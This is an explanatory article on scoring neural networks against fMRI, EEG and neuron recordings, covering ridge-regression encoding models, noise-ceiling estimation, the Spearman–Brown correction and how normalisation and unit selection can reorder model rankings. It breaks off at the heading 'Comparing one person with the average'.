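# Fair comparison of many neural networks against brain data

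## What is measured when a network is compared with a brain?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that passes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, through a series of layers. Each layer contains many simple units, and each unit has a numerical value, called its activation, that depends on the activations in earlier layers. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units until the network does some task well, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text.

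Neuroscientists use these networks as candidate models of the brain. They present the same inputs to the networks and to people or monkeys, record the brain's activity, and rank the networks by how well their activations predict the recordings. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) scored more than 600 vision networks this way against eight sets of recordings. A network's rank depends partly on its design, but also on the noise in the recordings, how the researchers fitted the predictions, and the network's training data. The ranking alone does not separate these effects.

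### Recording the brain

Suppose a volunteer lies in a scanner and looks at 1,000 photographs, three times each. The scanner uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to measure changes in blood oxygen caused by neural activity. It measures these changes in small blocks of tissue called voxels, of which a typical dataset has about 100,000. For each voxel, the researcher estimates one response per photograph, averaging over the three viewings to reduce noise. The result is a table with a row for each photograph and a column for each voxel.

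The general term for one column is a recording unit, which *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) uses for both voxels and electrodes. In some animal studies the unit is a single neuron. The survey *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (Oota, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the different strengths of the recording instruments. fMRI locates activity well but takes one to four seconds to scan the whole brain, which is much slower than thought. Electroencephalography (EEG, electrodes on the scalp) and magnetoencephalography (MEG, magnetic sensors around the head) time activity precisely but locate it poorly. Electrocorticography (ECoG) puts electrodes on the surface of the brain, and microelectrodes go into the tissue, so both require surgery.

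If the volunteer hears a story instead of looking at photographs, each row of the table stands for a moment in time. Blood responds to neural activity with a delay, so the researcher has to line up the story with the later signal. Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025), in *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, do this by entering every property of the stimulus at several delays and fitting a separate weight for each delay. They therefore don't have to assume that blood flow has the same time course everywhere in the brain.

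### Fitting the prediction

The researcher runs the same 1,000 photographs through the network and saves the activations of one layer. If the layer has 5,000 units, each photograph gets 5,000 numbers, called its features. The researcher then fits a mapping, a set of weights that turns the features into a predicted response for one voxel, without changing the trained network's own connections. The whole function from activations to predicted response is called an encoding model.

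The usual way to find the weights is ridge regression. The researcher sets aside 200 photographs for the test and, for each voxel separately, uses the other 800 to solve

$$\hat{\mathbf b} = \arg\min_{\mathbf b} \; \|\mathbf y - X\mathbf b\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathbf b\|_2^2$$

Here $\mathbf y$ is the list of the voxel's $n = 800$ measured responses, one for each photograph in the fit. The table of features, $X$, has $n$ rows and $p = 5{,}000$ columns. $\mathbf b$ is a list of $p$ weights, and $X\mathbf b$ is the list of predictions those weights produce. The notation $\|\cdot\|_2^2$ means "square every entry and add them up", so the first term is the total squared error of the predictions. The second term is the total squared size of the weights, multiplied by a positive number $\lambda$ that the researcher has to set. $\hat{\mathbf b}$ is the "$\arg\min$", the choice of $\mathbf b$ that makes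 the sum of the two terms as small as possible. In practice the researcher also subtracts averages beforehand or adds a constant to the prediction, so that the weights need not account for the voxel's average level.

The second term is needed because, with 5,000 weights and only 800 photographs, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. Most of them predict new data badly, as Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues (2022) explain in *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression*. For example, suppose two features are identical on all 800 photographs, and a voxel's response is always twice their common value. Weights of 1 and 1 fit perfectly, but so do weights of 101 and −99. On a new photograph where the two features differ slightly, the second pair magnifies the difference and predicts badly. The squared weights add up to 2 for the first pair and 20,002 for the second,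 so the penalty rules out the second pair. It also pulls the first pair's weights slightly below 1.

A $\lambda$ that is too small lets the weights fit noise, and one that is too large makes the predictions vary too little. Researchers choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation. They try values across several orders of magnitude, fit the weights on part of the 800 photographs, and keep the value that gives the best predictions on the rest.

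Most researchers deliberately keep the mapping linear, a weighted sum, although it could be more elaborate. The pixels of a photograph contain all the information about its content, so a sufficiently powerful nonlinear function could extract "dog" from them and predict a voxel that responds to dogs. Dupré la Tour and colleagues point out that this would not make pixels a good account of what the voxel represents. When a linear mapping predicts well, the layer already contains the relevant information in explicit form, because a weighted sum is enough to predict the voxel's response from it. Even a linear mapping has half a billion fitted numbers if there are 100,000 voxels and 5,000 weights per voxel.

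### From predictions to a rank

With so many fitted numbers, success on the 800 photographs proves little, and this is why the researcher held back the other 200. The encoding model predicts each voxel's response to them, and the Pearson correlation measures how well the predictions follow the measurements:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(y_t-\bar y)(\hat y_t-\bar{\hat y})}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(y_t-\bar y)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat y_t-\bar{\hat y})^2}}$$

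$T$ is the number of test photographs, 200 here. $y_t$ is the voxel's measured response to photograph $t$, $\hat y_t$ is the predicted response, and $\bar y$ and $\bar{\hat y}$ are their averages over the test photographs. The numerator is large when the predicted and measured responses are above their averages for the same photographs. The denominator scales the result to between −1 and 1. A value of 1 means a perfect increasing linear relation between predictions and measurements, and 0 means no linear relation.

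The correlation ignores scale and offset, so a model whose predictions are all double the measured values still has a correlation of 1. The main alternative, $R^2$, penalises such errors. It is 1 minus the ratio of the summed squared prediction errors to the summed squared deviations of the measurements from their mean, and it is negative when a model does worse than guessing the mean. Some papers report a squared correlation instead. A correlation of 0.7 becomes 0.49 when squared, so readers comparing two papers have to check which quantity each one used.

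Averaging over units gives the network's brain score:

$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} r_i$$

where $m$ is the number of recording units and $r_i$ is the correlation for unit $i$. Many researchers first divide each $r_i$ by an estimate of the noise ceiling, the highest correlation that a perfect model could reach on those noisy data, and the result is a normalised score. They then repeat the procedure for the next network, and the next, and sort the list.

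### Comparison without a mapping

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), the main alternative, does not predict single units. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) proposed the method to avoid having to match each unit of a model to a channel of a recording. RSA instead compares which stimuli each system treats as alike. The researcher takes every pair of stimuli and computes how different their two activity patterns are in the brain, then does the same for the network. This gives two square tables, known as dissimilarity matrices, and the score is the correlation between them. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics*, for example, used 118 images, which make 6,903 distinct pairs, and compared the network's matrices with matrices from both fMRI and MEG. RSA needs no extra data for fitting, which is why Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in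 *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, preferred it for models with up to 2.9 million units. The drawback is that every feature counts with whatever strength it has in the network, so fitting can change how well a network scores. In their study, no layer of a deep network reached the noise ceiling for human inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the brain's system for recognising objects, but the same network did after they recombined and reweighted its features using separate images.

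### Where the rankings came from

Yamins, Hong and colleagues gave the practice its present form in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014). They recorded from 168 sites in the IT cortex of two macaques as the animals looked at 5,760 images of objects on unrelated backgrounds. They then generated almost 6,000 small networks, measured how well each one sorted the objects into categories, and fitted a weighted sum of its outputs to the responses at each site. Networks that sorted better also predicted the responses better, with a correlation of 0.55 across networks drawn at random and 0.78 across networks tuned for sorting.

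They then built a larger network for object recognition, which predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly double the figure for the best earlier models. That 48.5% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.70. They used neural data only for the final weights. A hypothetical model with perfect access to the category labels predicted IT significantly worse, so knowing the categories was not enough to match the network.

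Later the same year, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte published their RSA study comparing 37 model representations with human and monkey IT. The closest match was a deep network trained on more than a million labelled photographs. Models without such training largely failed to reproduce the way IT separates animate from inanimate things.

Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018) turned the comparison into a public leaderboard, *Brain-Score*. They fitted networks to 88 neurons in V4, an area that feeds into IT, and 168 in IT itself. They used partial least squares instead of ridge regression. This method first condenses the features into a few combinations, here 25. Each area's score was the median over its neurons, and the overall Brain-Score was the mean of the V4 score, the IT score and a score for matching human errors in object recognition. DenseNet-169 came first with .549, followed by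 CORnet-S with .544 and ResNet-101 with .542, and the top seven networks were within .009 of each other. VGG-19 had the best V4 score but came 17th out of 25 overall. Schrimpf and colleagues warned that the benchmark could show that one model was better than another without showing why.

In *The neural architecture of language*, Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) scored 43 language models on two fMRI datasets and one ECoG dataset, using only voxels, electrodes or regions in the brain's language network. They fitted an ordinary linear regression on 80% of the stimuli, tested it on the remaining 20%, and repeated this five times with different test sets. The best model overall was GPT2-xl, which predicts the next word from the words before it. Its normalised score was close to 100% for two of the datasets and 32% for the third, in which people listened to stories.

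### Two scores that cannot be compared

Alder and Birch are two invented language models. One laboratory publishes a brain score of 0.24 for Alder, and another publishes 0.16 for Birch. Alder seems well ahead.

But the laboratories used different recordings. Alder's volunteers read each sentence three times in the scanner, while Birch's heard a story only once, so Birch could not average away noise across repetitions. Such differences can change the noise ceiling substantially. Schrimpf and colleagues estimated ceilings of 0.32, 0.17 and 0.20 for their three language datasets, against 0.82 for an earlier set of recordings from monkey IT. Suppose the ceiling is 0.32 for Alder's data and 0.20 for Birch's. The normalised scores are then 0.75 for Alder and 0.80 for Birch, so Birch's is higher, provided that both ceiling estimates are right.

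The laboratories also used different fitting procedures for the two networks. Alder's laboratory tried all 48 of the network's layers, reported the best, and tuned $\lambda$ for every voxel. Birch's laboratory used the last layer and one fixed $\lambda$. The number of stimuli also affects the score. Gokce and colleagues found that using more brain data to fit the mapping raised scores more than training the network further or fine-tuning it on brain data. A laboratory with a longer recording session could therefore report a higher score for the same network.

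Models also differ in their training: Alder trained on 40 billion words and Birch on 100 million. If Alder scored higher with the same fit on the same recordings, the reason might be its design or the extra text. There is evidence that each can matter. In the 2021 study, GPT2-xl with random connection strengths, before any training, still reached an average normalised score of about 51%, although the mapping was fitted as usual. Among vision networks, Gokce and colleagues found wide gaps between families of designs after a little training and much narrower ones after a lot. CORnet-S, whose design borrows from the visual cortex, scored well with minimal training. Vision transformers, whose design does not, scored lower at first but could overtake it with more training.

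## What is the highest score a model could reach on noisy data?

Dividing the scores by the noise ceilings moved Birch ahead of Alder, so a mistake in either ceiling could have put the wrong model first. Researchers can't measure a ceiling directly, so they estimate it, with some error, from how much the brain's responses vary when the same stimulus repeats. This is simplest when one subject sees every test stimulus several times. If no subject saw any stimulus twice, researchers have to estimate the ceiling from other people's brain responses, which is harder.

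### Signal, noise and the ceiling

Take a single voxel. The researcher shows each of $T$ test photographs $n$ times, and the voxel's response to photograph $t$ on showing $\ell$ is

$$y_t^{(\ell)} = s_t + e_t^{(\ell)}$$

The signal $s_t$ is the part of the response that is the same every time the photograph is shown. The noise $e_t^{(\ell)}$ is everything else, including scanner errors, randomness in the neurons, and brain activity unrelated to the photograph. It averages to zero and is independent of the signal and of the noise on other showings. If a viewer's heart rate jumps at the same moment of a film on every viewing, Maier and colleagues also count the effect on the recording as signal, because a model of the film could in principle predict it.

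The signal has variance $\sigma_s^2$ across photographs (the average squared distance from its mean), and the noise on one showing has variance $\sigma_e^2$. Averaging the $n$ showings doesn't change the signal, but it divides the noise variance by $n$ because independent errors partly cancel. The averaged response $\bar y$ therefore has variance $\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2/n$.

Now correlate $\bar y$ with the predictions $\hat y$ of any model. Over many photographs the noise adds nothing to the numerator of the correlation, because it does not rise and fall with the predictions. It does add to the spread of the responses, which is in the denominator. So

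$$\mathrm{Corr}(\hat y, \bar y) = \mathrm{Corr}(\hat y, s)\times\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_e^2/n}}$$

The correlation with the signal, $\mathrm{Corr}(\hat y, s)$, depends on the model and cannot exceed 1. The square root depends only on the recording and is the noise ceiling. Dividing a raw score by the ceiling gives $\mathrm{Corr}(\hat y, s)$, the correlation the model would have with noise-free responses. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient*, a blog post from April 2026, derives the same ceiling by searching over all possible functions of the stimulus. The best function is the signal itself, up to scale and offset.

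Suppose the voxel has signal variance 1 and noise variance 4, and the subject sees each photograph ten times. Averaging the ten responses reduces the noise variance to 0.4, so the ceiling is $\sqrt{1/1.4} = 0.845$. A model that scores 0.60 on this voxel has reached 0.71 of the ceiling. With a single showing, the ceiling would be 0.45 and the same model would score about 0.32. With forty showings, the ceiling would be 0.95 and the model would score about 0.68.

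This ceiling accounts only for noise in the test data, so Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019) call it the "test-data-noise ceiling" in *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*. It does not account for the error that comes from fitting the mapping on a limited number of noisy responses. In their simulations, they fitted ridge regression to the same features that had generated the responses, and the predictions still fell short of the ceiling, even with the best choice of $\lambda$. Part of the gap between a network's score and its ceiling can therefore come from the fitting rather than from the network.

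### Estimating the ceiling from two halves

In a real recording the researcher doesn't know $\sigma_s^2$ or $\sigma_e^2$. Split-half reliability gets round this by comparing the recording with itself. The researcher divides the ten showings at random into two groups of five, averages the responses within each group, and correlates the two averages across photographs. The halves share the signal but not the noise, so for the example voxel the correlation should be

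$$r_{\text{half}} = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_e^2/5} = \frac{1}{1.8} = 0.556$$

This is the reliability of an average over five showings, and the model's score uses ten. The Spearman–Brown formula makes the conversion. Charles Spearman and William Brown were psychologists who published it in 1910 to predict how much more reliable a mental test becomes when it has more questions. If a measurement has reliability $\rho$, one that is $k$ times as long has reliability

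$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

The formula is easier to follow as a ratio of signal to noise. A reliability of 0.556 means that 0.556 of the variance is signal and 0.444 is noise, a ratio of 1.25 to 1. Doubling the number of showings halves the noise variance, so the ratio becomes 2.5 to 1 and the signal's share is $2.5/3.5 = 0.714$. This equals $1/1.4$, the signal's share of the variance in the ten-showing average. Its square root is the ceiling, 0.845.

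The result of any one split depends partly on chance, so researchers average over many random splits. Maier and colleagues recommend averaging after the Spearman–Brown correction, setting a negative average to zero, and then taking the square root. The formula in *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* takes the root within every split, which fails when two halves correlate negatively. That post also describes one monkey laboratory's working standard, which was to use the estimator on hundreds of images with about 50 repetitions each. Many fMRI experiments have far fewer repetitions.

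Some researchers calculate lower and upper bounds on the ceiling instead of correcting the correlation. *The time course of visuo-semantic representations in the human brain* (2025), an EEG study with 80 presentations of each test image, used the average of 40 presentations as the model's target. The lower bound was the correlation between the two halves of 40. The upper bound was the correlation between one half and the average of all 80, which is too high because that average includes the half's own noise. For the example voxel, with halves of five, the same method gives bounds of 0.556 and 0.882. The true ceiling for an average of five showings, 0.745, is between them, but the range is too wide to be very useful. If the subject had seen each photograph 80 times, the bounds would be 0.909 and 0.977.

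### Estimating the noise from its spread

The across-trial variance method uses the same repetitions without splitting them. For each photograph, the researcher computes the variance of the ten responses. The signal is identical in all ten, so this variance is pure noise, and its average over photographs estimates $\sigma_e^2$, here 4. Dividing by ten gives the noise left in the averaged responses, 0.4. The variance of the averaged responses across photographs is 1.4, and subtracting 0.4 leaves 1.0 for the signal. The estimated ceiling is

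$$\widehat{NC} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t(\bar y_t) - \frac{1}{n}\,\overline{\mathrm{Var}_\ell(y_t^{(\ell)})}}{\mathrm{Var}_t(\bar y_t)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1.4-0.4}{1.4}} = 0.845$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_t$ is the variance across photographs, $\mathrm{Var}_\ell$ is the variance across showings, and the bar over $\mathrm{Var}_\ell$ means the average over photographs.

The variance across showings needs the divisor $n-1$ instead of $n$. Dividing by $n$ gives an average noise variance of 3.6 instead of 4 and raises the ceiling to 0.862. The researcher also has to subtract each trial's mean, where a trial is one full pass through the stimuli. Otherwise, a slight upward shift of the whole recording during one pass would count as noise in the responses to individual photographs. In the fMRI and EEG recordings that Maier and colleagues examined, the across-trial and split-half estimates nearly coincided.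 They prefer the across-trial method when the number of repetitions is odd and can't be split equally.

### Where both estimators fail

Both methods end with a square root, and the number under it can come out negative by chance. Researchers then set that number to zero, which pushes the average estimate upwards for voxels with a weak signal. Voxels with a strong signal hardly ever need this correction.

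For a voxel with practically no signal, the correlation between the two halves of its data should be about zero, but with 100 photographs it will typically miss by about 0.1 in either direction. If the correlation is 0.1, the Spearman–Brown correction raises it to 0.18, and taking the square root gives a ceiling estimate of 0.43. If it is −0.1, the estimate is 0. The two estimates average 0.21, even though the errors are equal and opposite and the true ceiling is near 0.

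Maier and colleagues found this upward bias in simulated recordings, where they knew the true ceiling. They modelled one set of simulations on an fMRI dataset with 12 presentations of 100 images, and another on an EEG dataset with 80 presentations of 200 images. Both methods overestimated the ceiling when it was low and there were few presentations, but the bias disappeared with more presentations. Adding stimuli also helps, but slowly. For weak units, the error at first shrinks with the fourth root of the number of stimuli, so halving it takes sixteen times as many stimuli.

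Both estimators can instead underestimate the ceiling when the signal itself changes from one showing to the next. A photograph may evoke a different response once it is familiar, and an electrode may sit in a slightly different place in the next session. A model could predict part of that change from the conditions of the trial, but both estimators treat that part as noise. Maier and colleagues show that the resulting underestimate shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$. Suppose the example voxel's response also varies in this way, with a variance of 0.5. With ten showings, the across-trial estimate is then about 0.82 instead of 0.845. With two, it is about 0.41, while the true ceiling is 0.58.

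When a researcher suspects such changes, Maier and colleagues advise treating the estimated ceiling as a lower bound and reporting an interval for the normalised score. The lower end is the raw score, which assumes a ceiling of 1. The upper end is the raw score divided by the estimated ceiling, capped at 1. For a raw score of 0.60 and an estimated ceiling of 0.82, the interval runs from 0.60 to 0.73. An interval is less precise than a single number, but the repetitions cannot determine the ceiling exactly.

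Noise shared between showings inflates both estimates because it looks like signal. Slow scanner drift can produce such noise when the showings fall in the same run (one uninterrupted stretch of scanning), which is one reason researchers filter drift out first.

### The missing square root

The two halves correlated at 0.556, and the Spearman–Brown formula raised this to a reliability of 0.714. This value needs a further step before the brain score can be divided by it, even though both are correlations.

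Van Bree, Styrnal and Hebart (2025) point out in *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* that split-half reliability is the highest *explained variance* a perfect model could reach, even though it is itself a correlation coefficient. Researchers who read it as the highest possible correlation set the ceiling too low, which makes their models look closer to it than they are. In a systematic analysis of the literature, van Bree and colleagues found that this mistaken reading was the most common one.

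Reliability is the correlation between two noisy measurements, so noise lowers it twice. A perfect model's predictions contain no noise, so noise lowers their correlation with the data only once. If each measurement correlates with the signal at 0.845, two measurements correlate with each other at $0.845 \times 0.845 = 0.714$, but a perfect model would correlate with either one at 0.845.

A raw correlation of 0.60 is 0.36 when squared, and there are two correct ways to normalise it and two wrong ones:

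| Score | Divided by | Result | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, 0.60 | Ceiling, 0.845 | 0.71 | Correct, as a share of the highest correlation |
| Squared correlation, 0.36 | Reliability, 0.714 | 0.50 | Correct, as a share of the explainable variance |
| Correlation, 0.60 | Reliability, 0.714 | 0.84 | Wrong: square root missing |
| Squared correlation, 0.36 | Ceiling, 0.845 | 0.43 | Wrong: unwanted square root |

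The model accounts for half of the explainable variance, but omitting the square root makes it appear to reach 84% of the maximum score. A perfect model, with a raw score of 0.845, would appear to reach 118%. The error multiplies the normalised score by 1 over the true ceiling, so it is larger for noisier data. A score rises by 5% on very clean data with a ceiling of 0.95, and doubles on noisy data with a ceiling of 0.5. A comparison of models across two such datasets would therefore partly reflect the difference in noise.

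In *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity*, Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues (2021) split 20 runs of fMRI data into halves, repeating the split ten times. They described the Spearman–Brown-corrected correlation between the halves as the maximum accuracy their encoding models could attain, and did not mention taking its square root. If those accuracies were plain correlations, the ceiling was too low, because it should have been the square root of that value.

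d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2025), in *TRIBE*, got the formula right and then misread the result. They trained a network to predict fMRI responses to films in 1,000 patches of cortex, and estimated the ceiling from two films that every participant saw twice. With $\rho_{\text{self}}$ for the correlation between the two viewings, their ceiling is

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+1/\rho_{\text{self}}}}$$

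This is the Spearman–Brown formula for a doubling, with the square root included. The average normalised score was 0.54, which they described as 54% of the explainable variance. But 0.54 is a ratio of correlations, so the share of the variance is its square, about 0.3. By this estimate of the ceiling, the network leaves roughly 70% of the explainable variance unexplained, not 46%.

There may also be an error in the opposite direction. The formula gives the ceiling for the *average* of two viewings. If d'Ascoli and colleagues scored their predictions against single viewings, the right ceiling was lower, at $\sqrt{\rho_{\text{self}}}$, so the normalised score should have been higher than 0.54.

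Other researchers do match the score to the ceiling. In *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*, Rahimi, Yaghoobzadeh and Daliri (2025) divided the variance explained by particular features by the square of a ceiling estimated from other participants. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) correctly uses the square root of reliability for people's ratings of how authentic images look. It also accounts for noise in the networks, since ten variants of the same model gave somewhat different predictions. Its ceiling is the square root of the product of the human and model reliabilities. With a human reliability of 0.714 and a model reliability of 0.9, the ceiling would be 0.80, compared with 0.845 if only the human reliability were used.

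### How the estimators compare

Lage-Castellanos and colleagues tested the main estimators on simulated fMRI data, with 100 simulations for each condition. When the noise was independent from moment to moment, every method was correct on average, but the split-half estimates varied the most. In real fMRI noise, a high value tends to follow a high value. When the simulated noise had this property, methods that assumed independent noise overestimated the ceiling. When the responses also varied from run to run, only split-half reliability and a version of the across-trial method that used the variance between runs still matched the true ceiling.

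They then compared the methods on recordings from ten people who had each heard 168 sounds six times in a 7-tesla scanner. In all ten, the split-half ceiling was slightly higher on average than the one from run-to-run variance. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues say that six runs may be too few to estimate a variance well, or that the noise in the two halves may not have been fully independent. They suggest using the more conservative estimate, but which one is conservative depends on the claim, since a lower ceiling makes a model look better. Overall, their results favour the across-trial method, which was as accurate as split-half reliability and less variable.

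Pospisil and Bair (2021), in *The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model*, start from the score instead of the ceiling. They want the squared correlation between the model and the noise-free signal, and they ask how noise distorts each part of the usual formula. Their estimator is

$$\hat r^2_{ER} = \frac{\left(\sum_t (\hat y_t-\bar{\hat y})(\bar y_t-\bar{\bar y})\right)^2 - \frac{\hat\sigma_e^2}{n}\sum_t(\hat y_t-\bar{\hat y})^2}{\sum_t(\hat y_t-\bar{\hat y})^2\,\sum_t(\bar y_t-\bar{\bar y})^2 - \frac{\hat\sigma_e^2}{n}(T-1)\sum_t(\hat y_t-\bar{\hat y})^2}$$

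Here $\bar y_t$ is the average response to stimulus $t$, $\bar{\bar y}$ is the mean of those averages, $\hat y_t$ is the prediction with mean $\bar{\hat y}$, and $\hat\sigma_e^2$ is the estimated noise variance of the response to one showing. The subscript $ER$ stands for "expected response", their term for the signal. Without the two subtractions, the formula would be an ordinary squared correlation.

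The subtraction in the denominator removes the noise from the variance of the responses. Dividing a squared correlation by the across-trial estimate of the reliability has the same effect. The subtraction in the numerator adds a correction for chance correlations. Even a useless model has a squared correlation slightly above zero, since chance correlations become positive when squared, and dividing by a low reliability magnifies them. For example, if a unit's averaged responses contain nine times as much noise variance as signal variance and there are 50 test stimuli, a model unrelated to the signal would have a squared correlation of about 0.018 on average. Dividing by the reliability of 0.1 makes this 0.18, as if the model explained 18% of the explainable variance. Subtracting the expected chance contribution brings it back to about zero. Averaging unsquared correlations avoids this problem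 because positive and negative chance correlations cancel.

Pospisil and Bair checked the estimator on simulated neurons with 362 stimuli and four repeats, using a model that matched the signal perfectly. The ordinary squared correlation averaged 0.67 and theirs averaged 1.00. About half of the individual estimates were above 1, the maximum for a true squared correlation, because estimates that vary around a correct average of 1 must sometimes exceed it. In their tests, the estimator did better than all earlier ones. The derivation assumes that the noise has the same variance for every stimulus, so researchers may have to transform the data first, for instance by taking the square root of spike counts.

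No estimator can reliably correct the score for a recording that contains too little signal. For many of the real neurons that Pospisil and Bair analysed, the confidence interval for the corrected score ran from 0 to 1. In some modern datasets, up to about 40% of the recordings failed even a lenient signal-to-noise test.

### What division does to a ranking

Dividing every model's brain score by the same ceiling cannot change the order of the models. The ceiling then affects only the estimate of how much the best model could still improve. But dividing each unit's score by that unit's own ceiling before averaging, as Maier and colleagues do, can reverse a ranking.

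Suppose a recording has one reliable unit, with a ceiling of 0.8, and one noisy unit, with a ceiling of 0.2:

| | Reliable unit | Noisy unit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, raw score | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Model B, raw score | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Model A, divided by each ceiling | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.525 |
| Model B, divided by each ceiling | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.625 |

A leads on the raw scores, but B leads after division because division gives more weight to the noisy unit, where B is better. Dividing by 0.2 multiplies the noisy unit's scores by five, and dividing by 0.8 multiplies the reliable unit's scores by 1.25, so the noisy unit counts four times as much as the reliable one.

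The alternative is to average the scores and the ceilings first, then divide. The mean ceiling is 0.5, so A gets $0.33/0.5 = 0.66$ and B gets $0.32/0.5 = 0.64$. This ratio of means always keeps the order of the raw scores because the divisor is the same for every model, whereas the mean of ratios in the table can change the order.

Both averages are valid, but they measure different things. The mean of ratios measures how well a model accounts for the signal in each unit and weights all units equally, however hard their signals were to record. This is reasonable if the noise comes from the instrument and the noisy tissue matters as much as the rest. The ratio of means gives most weight to units with enough signal to distinguish between models, but a model can then score well by predicting only the part of the brain that scanners record best.

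Dividing by the ceiling also enlarges errors. With 200 test stimuli, a single correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.07, and dividing by 0.2 raises that to 0.35. B's advantage of 0.30 on the noisy unit is smaller than this error. A real recording has thousands of units, so much of the error averages out if it is independent between them, but neighbouring voxels often share their noise. Noisy units are also the most likely to have biased ceiling estimates. If the estimate for the noisy unit were 0.4 instead of 0.2, B's lead would fall from 0.10 to 0.025. If the researcher forgot the square root, the noisy unit would count sixteen times as much as the reliable one, and B would score an absurd 3.0 on it.

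Adjusting for noise could swap second and third place in the Algonauts 2025 competition, which d'Ascoli and colleagues won. Teams predicted four people's responses to films that were not in the training data, and the organisers ranked them by raw correlation. NCG came second with 0.2096 and SDA third with 0.2094. NCG led on participant 1 (0.2353 to 0.2233), while SDA led on participant 5 (0.1798 to 0.1718). The top five teams all scored lowest on participant 5, possibly because that person's data were noisier. If participant 5's ceiling were about 12% below a common ceiling for the other three, dividing each participant's score by their ceiling would put SDA second.

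A normalised score alone also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues compare a voxel with a correlation of 0.1 and a ceiling of 0.2 to one with a correlation of 0.4 and a ceiling of 0.8. Both have a normalised score of 0.5, but a correlation of 0.1 may not differ reliably from zero. They recommend reporting the raw score, the ceiling and the method used to estimate the ceiling.

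### Which units and datasets enter the average

Many researchers leave out unreliable units to avoid tiny divisors. In the example, dropping the noisy unit gives A 0.75 and B 0.65. A ranks above B again, so the ranking in effect depends on the reliability threshold for including units.

Reliability thresholds for including voxels vary widely. *Bottom-up and generative computations uniquely explain neural responses across the social brain* (2026) uses a deliberately liberal one for fMRI, keeping every voxel within each brain region whose split-half reliability was above 0. About half of all voxels with no signal would pass by chance. This does limited harm in that study because its RSA comparisons do not divide by each voxel's reliability. The same threshold would be risky in an analysis that divides each unit's score by its reliability, because a reliability just above zero can produce an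 enormous score. *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (2026) summarises 1,280 encoding models by averaging normalised squared correlations over "valid voxels", so the scores depend on which voxels count as valid.

A selection of units, such as voxels, is fair to the models only if it is the same for all of them and does not depend on how well any of them predicted the data. Keeping only the voxels that model A predicts significantly gives A an advantage. Selecting units by their reliability avoids this, but if the same repetitions are used both to select units and to estimate their ceilings, some units will be selected because their reliability came out high by luck. The ceilings for those units will be too high, so every model's normalised score on them will be too low.

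The choice of brain region can change the reported score even more than the choice of threshold. *Toward a realistic model of speech processing in the brain* (Millet, Caucheteux and colleagues, 2022) compared wav2vec 2.0, a network trained on recorded speech, with fMRI from 412 people listening to audiobooks. The network's scores averaged 19% of the noise ceiling but were as high as 74% around Heschl's gyrus, where sound first reaches the cortex. A researcher could therefore use the same network and recordings to report a nearly complete model, by analysing only early auditory cortex, or a very incomplete one, by averaging more widely.

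Dividing scores by their ceilings also changes how much each dataset counts when a benchmark averages several. The cleanest recordings have the most influence on an average of raw scores, because their scores, and usually the differences between them, are largest. Normalising shifts influence towards the noisier recordings. On the three language datasets that Schrimpf and colleagues used in 2021, an improvement of 0.01 in the raw correlation adds 0.031 to the normalised score where the ceiling is highest (0.32) and 0.059 where it is lowest (0.17). A model that gains a little on the noisiest dataset can therefore overtake one that gains more on the cleanest, and an error in one dataset's ceiling changes that dataset's weight for every model.

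The number of units in each dataset also affects the average. If one dataset has 10,000 voxels and another has 100 electrodes, pooling all the units gives the electrodes about 1% of the weight. Averaging within each dataset first gives them half.

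## Can other people's brains set the ceiling?

Split-half reliability and the across-trial variance method both need a person to see the same stimulus at least twice. Studies that use stories or films often cannot arrange this. Replaying a story takes time that could be used for new material, and a listener who knows the ending may respond differently the second time. Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *How does longer temporal context enhance multimodal narrative video processing* that the amount of data per person matters more than the number of people, because each person needs a separate encoding model.

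When no participant gets the same stimulus twice, researchers estimate the ceiling from other people. If twenty people hear the same story and activity in the same voxel rises and falls together in all of them, the story is the likely cause. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) had no repeated stimuli, so it took the ceiling from how much the responses varied between participants.

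In early sensory areas, where people respond alike, some researchers average responses across subjects as if they were repeated showings to one person. This works less well for language. Maier and colleagues explain that people differ more in higher-level areas and that their anatomy does not line up exactly, so averaging can cancel the signals of interest. Researchers therefore usually fit and score an encoding model for each person separately, and they need a ceiling for one person's response to a single hearing, which is the earlier $NC$ with one showing. If a voxel has signal variance $\sigma_s^2 = 1$ and noise variance $\sigma_e^2 = 3$, this ceiling is $\sqrt{1/(1+3)} = 0.50$. Recording more people can improve the estimate of the ceiling but doesn't raise the ceiling itself, because the model still has to predict one person's noisy response.

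### Comparing one person with the average

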